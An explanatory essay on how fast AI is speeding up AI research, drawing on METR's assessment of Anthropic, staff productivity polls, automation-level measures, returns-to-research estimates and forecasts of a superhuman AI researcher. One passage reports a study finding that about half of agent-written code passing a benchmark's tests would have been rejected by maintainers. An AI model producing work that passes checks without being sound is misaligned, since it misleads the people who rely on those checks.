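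Anthropic's safety policy sets a further threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

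### What benchmark scores leave out

Anthropic's index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR limits its main conclusion to such "well-specified" tasks. Models could be improving more slowly at other work. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code that AI agents wrote for a popular software benchmark, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests. The index could also understate progress, since METR saw signs that it had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

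Revenue is a rough check, because customers pay for models that are useful to them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of this acceleration may come from Anthropic making up more of the total. Its revenue has grown tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, so its rising share speeds up total growth even if neither company's growth accelerates.

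Counting discoveries is another alternative to benchmarks. In an August 2026 note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. A count of discoveries is closer to the goal of research than a benchmark score is, but it also rises when more people and agents are looking. All three fields also have fairly clear tests of success, such as whether an attack on a computer system works or whether an algorithm is faster. Even a large acceleration in these fields would therefore be weak evidence about research that has no such test.

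### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

One new method can speed up progress for a while without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI capability. It seemed to begin with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

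METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but its published conclusions don't rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Anthropic could have kept the growth of its training runs steady while giving researchers many more chips for experiments. It could also have hired faster or bought better data.

If the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, tripling research compute makes research 1.6 times as fast. Compute at leading companies has roughly tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, that growth would account for about 70 per cent of a doubling of research pace, so AI's share would be well below half.

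This calculation probably overstates compute's contribution. Compute also grew quickly in earlier years, but the pace stayed roughly steady because new ideas were getting harder to find. Only compute growth above the old trend can therefore explain why the pace has risen above its own. If Anthropic's research compute ended the year at 1.5 times its old trend, the extra compute would explain about a quarter of a doubling in pace. Compute would have to reach about 2.2 times the trend to explain half. METR's 80 per cent figure may already allow for this, because METR saw Anthropic's staff numbers and much of its compute data, but readers of the public report can't check.

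### Twelve times the productivity, twice the pace

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this is double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra argues that one should expect a gain this large if the company moves twice as fast.

1. Capabilities improve through both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
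2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old path, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary gain is now about tenfold.

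Tenfold is close to the staff's figure, but the match is weak confirmation. Cotra stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower, and almost any poll result between 4 and 12 would have seemed to fit. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

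Employees may also have meant different things by a speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition of a fourfold gain: the company would be just as happy to give up AI and instead have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. Someone who writes code 12 times faster but thinks no faster has much less than a twelvefold gain by this definition. The post also expresses doubt that Anthropic's models had produced a fourfold gain in this sense when the company reported one for Mythos.

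Even if both figures are right, we can't tell from them what happens next. A 12-fold gain on 55 per cent of the work, with the rest unchanged, doubles the overall pace under Amdahl's law. A 12-fold gain also doubles the pace under a formula in which labour can partly replace compute and the pace rises with labour^0.28.

| Gain in staff productivity | Pace if 45 per cent of the work can't speed up | Pace if labour can partly replace compute |
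|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 24 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Unlimited | 2.2 times | No limit |

The middle column implies that Anthropic has already gained nearly all the speed-up it can get without changing how it does research, while the right-hand column implies that it can keep getting faster. For gains of up to 24-fold, the two columns differ by at most 0.3. That is far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so we can't determine from the past year's data which column is right.

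### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research its own models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to internal records such as Slack messages. It found that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above.

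Claude didn't reach AL5 in any part of the work Anthropic measured, as Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* also reports. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with most of the longer tasks they completed. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. These findings support Paleka's argument that a company can speed up its research a great deal before its systems can do research alone.

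The scale describes how closely people direct the AI, not how much time it saves. A task that mostly consists of waiting for a training run, for example, could move from AL3 to AL4 and take just as long. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months therefore doesn't mean that research sped up by a similar amount. The rise may still matter later, because a person who no longer has to direct each step can supervise more work at once.

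Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Like token counts, this figure measures activity rather than results.

### Evidence for each premise

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't rule out limits that would only slow progress. For example, a shortage of chips could hold a company to twice its old pace when its researchers could otherwise reach five times the old pace.

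| Premise | What the company data add |
|---|---|
| Experiments are digital | Support. AI does large parts of more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work, which would be hard if that work needed hands |
| Results can be checked cheaply | Little. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and people still supervise the work |
| Small-scale results carry to large scale | Some support. The index measures finished models, so at least some new methods worked at full size, but nobody outside knows how many failed there |
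| Thinking and coding limit progress | Mixed. Faster staff seem to have sped up the company, but by much less than their own reported gain |
| Results make the researchers better | Support for the feedback, since staff report larger gains with each new model, but not for its being strong enough to sustain itself |

On the last premise, the data can't show what would happen if better algorithms had to sustain the acceleration alone, because Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing during the year. They also don't give the gain in research productivity per index point, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate would have to reach about 15 per cent.

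### Between proofs and drug trials

Amdahl's law gives a rough way to place AI research between mathematics and drug development. In the rentosertib project, the part that AI sped up had taken about a third of the total time. For a mathematician who needs only thought, that share would be close to 100 per cent. The table shows what different combinations of the disputed figures imply about the share in AI research, assuming everything else kept its old speed.

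| | Company moves 1.4 times as fast | Company moves 2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Staff 3 times as productive | 43 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Staff 12 times as productive | 31 per cent | 55 per cent |

If METR's and the staff's figures are both right, AI research falls roughly in the middle. If METR's figure is right but the staff overstated their productivity gain, AI research is closer to mathematics, because a smaller gain would have had the same effect on the company. If the lower estimate of 1.4 and the staff's figure are right, AI research gains no more from faster thinking than the rentosertib project did.

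These shares can change more easily in AI research than in drug development. A year-long trial takes a year however much a company spends, but an AI company can buy more chips for its experiments or learn to rely on smaller experiments.

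## How the choice of comparison changes forecasts

AI research resembles mathematics in some ways and drug development, chip design or ordinary software in others, and machines have sped these fields up by very different amounts. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different track records, and those records alone aren't enough to decide which class to use. For example, an insurer pricing life cover for a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will find different death rates for 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and too few people in all three groups to give a reliable rate. The insurer can wait for more cases, but companies will automate AI research for the first time only once.

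### Apes, farms and factories

The best-known debate of this kind is between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson, an economist, compared advanced AI with the arrival of farming and of industry. Economic growth sped up greatly each time, but the new methods spread, and no single farm or factory pulled far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky compared AI with the arrival of human intelligence. Human brains are built much like those of other apes, yet only humans built cities.

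Yudkowsky and Hanson each rejected the other's reference class. Yudkowsky objected that people had the same kind of brain throughout economic history, so it is a poor guide to what happens when thinking itself improves. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's theory had not been tested on a range of other cases, as the economists' theories had. They mostly agreed about what had happened to farmers and apes, so more historical evidence would not have settled their dispute.

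Such an argument can be at least partly settled if the reference classes lead to different predictions about something observable before the final outcome. Suppose that in early 2026 a forecaster thought AI research equally likely to behave like mathematics, software or laboratory science. The forecaster put the chance that Anthropic's pace would double by October at 50 per cent if AI research behaves like mathematics, 25 per cent if it behaves like software and 5 per cent if it behaves like laboratory science. If the pace does double, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the mathematics view from a third to about 63 per cent, while the software view falls slightly to 31 per cent and the laboratory view drops to 6 per cent. These estimates are disputable, but the forecaster has to make them before seeing the result, which makes it harder to adjust the reference class to fit the result.

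Linch compares AI research with only two classes, mathematics and entrepreneurship, and infers from Anthropic's doubled pace that it is closer to mathematics. The doubling may well be evidence against the comparison with entrepreneurship, but it doesn't show that AI research is like mathematics. The pace could also double in a field where very fast researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips.

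### Returns to research by field

Choosing a reference class usually means choosing numbers for the forecast, most importantly the returns to research, *r*. Eth and Davidson measure *r* as the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* for several kinds of software. Eth and Davidson add figures for computer hardware from Davidson's earlier work.

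| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware, over several decades | About 7 | Not given |
| Graphics chips used for AI, 2006–2022 | About 5 | Not given |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
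| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.8 | Not given |

If AI systems did all the research and nothing else limited them, progress would accelerate with an *r* above 1 and slow down with an *r* below 1. Among the four fields with intervals, only SAT solvers have an *r* clearly above 1.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented in 2020 that steady progress in crops, drugs and chips took rising research effort. People often cite this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't rule out a runaway in AI, which depends on how fast effort has to rise compared with the progress it produces. Chips had very high returns, since each doubling of total research halved the cost of computing five to seven times, though Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high. Chip research still needed ever more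 people because a constant number of researchers takes longer and longer to double the total research done, and chips couldn't do the research needed to improve them. If they could have, returns that high would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate.

The fields with good data may also be unusual. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom's team as saying it chose cases mainly by whether it could match a research effort to a result. The team wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and it couldn't count all the relevant research. AI has also borrowed from many fields, so it may resemble lighting more than the cases Bloom's team could measure.

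Even within one field, an estimate of *r* depends on which researchers one counts. The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose a chess program's efficiency doubles every year. If the number of people working on the best chess programs also doubles every year, *r* is 1. If one counts everyone who works on game-playing programs, and that number doubles only every three years, *r* is 3. Erdil and colleagues see a case for either count. The chess program Stockfish made a sudden leap in 2020, when it adopted neural networks. Much of the research behind neural networks happened outside chess, so a count of chess programmers leaves it out.

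Erdil and colleagues report that, in many cases, no measure of research effort explained the data significantly better than a model in which effort had no effect. Nobody believes that research effort is useless, so the data are probably too poor to show how much it matters.

Eth and Davidson start from these estimates, giving most weight to computer vision, and then adjust them. Improvements made after training, such as software that gives a model tools, add to the gains from better training methods and might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to doing the same things with less computing power, might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because past progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth. The adjustments are as large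 as the differences between fields, and they are based mostly on judgement.

### From a comparison to a growth rate

A simple model shows what these numbers mean for the pace of progress. It starts from a rule that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Erdil and colleagues also use:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here *A* is efficiency, *I* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, which can happen when researchers duplicate one another's work. The returns to research, *r*, equal λ/β.

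Suppose AI systems take over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, which can run more of them as efficiency rises. If research effort rises in proportion to *A*^*s*, where *s* is the weight of AI labour in research, the growth rate varies as

*A*^(*s*λ − β)

Progress accelerates if the exponent is positive, which requires *r* to be greater than 1/*s*. (This *s* is different from the *s* in Amdahl's law or in Cunningham and colleagues' feedback condition.)

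If labour is all that counts, *s* is 1. With λ at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency then cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if *r* is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if *r* is 1, and raises it by 19 per cent if *r* is 2. Eth and Davidson's adjusted range for *r*, 0.5 to 2, therefore includes both a clear slowdown and a clear acceleration. If *s* is instead 0.55, the labour exponent in the earlier calculation about Anthropic's compute, *r* has to be above 1.8 for growth to accelerate. The intervals for all four software fields, even SAT solvers, include values above and below 1.8.

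The next table gives values of *s* and *r* for different views of AI research, and the time each view implies for ten doublings of efficiency, or about a thousandfold gain. Every row assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which is Eth and Davidson's rough estimate of the recent pace.

| AI research is like | *s* | *r* | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
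| Mathematics, with the returns of SAT solvers | 1 | 3.5 | Rises 28 per cent | 2.1 years |
| Software that needs only thought, with the returns of computer vision | 1 | 1.4 | Rises 10 per cent | 3.3 years |
| Software that also needs chips for experiments | 0.55 | 1.4 | Falls 6 per cent | 6.5 years |
| Laboratory science, with moderate returns | 0.2 | 1 | Falls 24 per cent | 23 years |
| Laboratory science, with the returns of graphics chips | 0.2 | 5 | Stays the same | 5 years |

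The values for laboratory science are illustrative, and SAT solvers are only a stand-in for mathematics, chosen because a computer can check their answers exactly. The model also leaves out growth in the company's chips and assumes the same starting pace under every view, which is unrealistic. Even so, forecasts with the same assumptions about today can differ by two decades solely because they use different comparisons.

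Comparing AI research with laboratory science doesn't lead to a single forecast either. If experiments limit the pace but each discovery brings a large gain, as in chips, progress can continue at a steady rate even if extra thought adds little. A sceptic who compares AI research with biology therefore has to argue both that experiments matter a great deal and that new ideas quickly get harder to find.

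Eth and Davidson's lower range for *r* already allows for fixed hardware, so a forecaster who uses it and also sets *s* to 0.55 counts the shortage of chips twice and will be too pessimistic.

Growth can be fast for a while even as it slows, so a forecaster who is sure that progress will eventually fizzle out can't conclude that the first year will be slow. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in a month. They in effect set λ to 1, so the slowdown is steeper than in the table, and each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in a little under a year.

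### Forecasts since METR's report

Published forecasts have moved a long way in a year, partly because of assumptions like these. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than in its previous model. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation.

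In November 2026 the group moved the other way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their models, updated less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

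They tried several ways of extending the recent evidence.

| What Lifland and colleagues extend | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The recent improvement in AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The growing gain in research productivity from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
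| The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how productive AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

Here the reference class is AI research itself over the past year or so. This avoids doubtful comparisons with chess or crops, but the methods are less independent than they look, because most rely heavily on evidence from one company and several use METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, the dates based on it are all too early.

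The earliest date is also the hardest to trust. Lifland and colleagues get it by discarding every run of their model that doesn't match METR's finding. This is a sensible correction if the model was wrong about 2026 because a few parameters were off, but if its structure was wrong, the remaining runs have the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but couldn't reach strong conclusions. When they also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up from AI in May, it predicted slower progress, because the speed-up had risen less steeply since then than in the typical run.

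The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra now writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Linch thinks superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling was a one-off. Three years at a constant double pace would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate, compared with fourteen if the pace rose each year from two to four to eight times the old rate.

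The AI companies' own dates are also early, though it is less clear what they compare AI research with. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is unlikely to come true. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. That date is a target, so it doesn't show how likely OpenAI thinks success is. Companies have the best data on their own progress, but they also want to impress customers, investors and recruits.

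Among those who forecast slower progress, Naam groups the easily checked parts of AI research with chess and Go, but he expects diminishing returns for AI research as a whole unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a broader comparison between AI and earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change how people worked. That comparison is more relevant to how quickly AI spreads through the economy than to how quickly a company improves its own models, since a company can start using a new model internally before anyone else adopts it.

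Forecasters can disagree even about whether a forecast has been right so far. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam points out that the scenario had AI systems succeeding by July 2026 at 80 per cent of coding tasks that take a person about 11 hours, roughly 44 times as long as the 15 minutes for OpenAI's internal research tasks. Both sides could be right, since a company can be ahead of the scenario in speed-up but behind it in autonomy.

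### Whether measurements can replace comparisons

One might object that these comparisons are no longer needed. AI companies can now measure how much AI speeds up their research, and a formula can turn the measurements into a forecast without reference to biology or mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they split their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

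Better data would certainly rule out some forecasts, and figures from the company itself would be much more relevant than an estimate from Stockfish.

But using a parameter measured before automation is also a comparison. The estimate of *r* for computer vision describes human researchers whose computing power was growing every year. Applying it to millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips assumes that the new situation resembles the old one in the ways that affect *r*. This assumption is easy to overlook because a number such as 1.4 looks more objective than the statement "AI research is like computer vision was". Cunningham and colleagues stress that such parameters needn't stay constant, so even an accurate measurement in 2026 may no longer hold in 2028.

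The pace of progress is an especially poor measure of how strong the feedback is. Research can be fast without its results speeding up further research, and in Burtsev's model, feedback can become strong enough to amplify each gain before progress visibly accelerates. A company could therefore wrongly conclude that a steady trend was safe to extend, or that a sudden acceleration meant a runaway had begun.

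The AI Futures Project's failed forecast shows how far a model's parameters can mislead. People who knew the field well built the model, with explicit equations and probability distributions for its parameters, yet even its most aggressive version proved wrong within three months. Either the parameters were badly wrong, or METR is wrong and the new forecasts rest on a bad measurement. In both cases, forecasters with a numerical model still had to judge whether the past was a good guide.

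The strongest reply to this is that some comparisons require much less extrapolation than others. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. Predicting from that period what happens when it leads half still requires extrapolation, but far less than predicting from chess programs or wind tunnels. Each step towards automation also tests the earlier comparisons. If Anthropic's staff became 24 times as productive while the company's pace only slightly more than doubled, that would favour the view that experiments set a firm limit. A clear rise in pace with no extra chips or staff would count against that view.

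Outsiders can make such tests only if companies publish both sides of the comparison. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in November that the company would publish an analysis of its own speed in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat. Outsiders could learn little from an overall speed-up about which comparison fits best. They could estimate *s* from figures for staff productivity and experimental compute over the same months, and *r* as well if they also had a measure of algorithmic efficiency.
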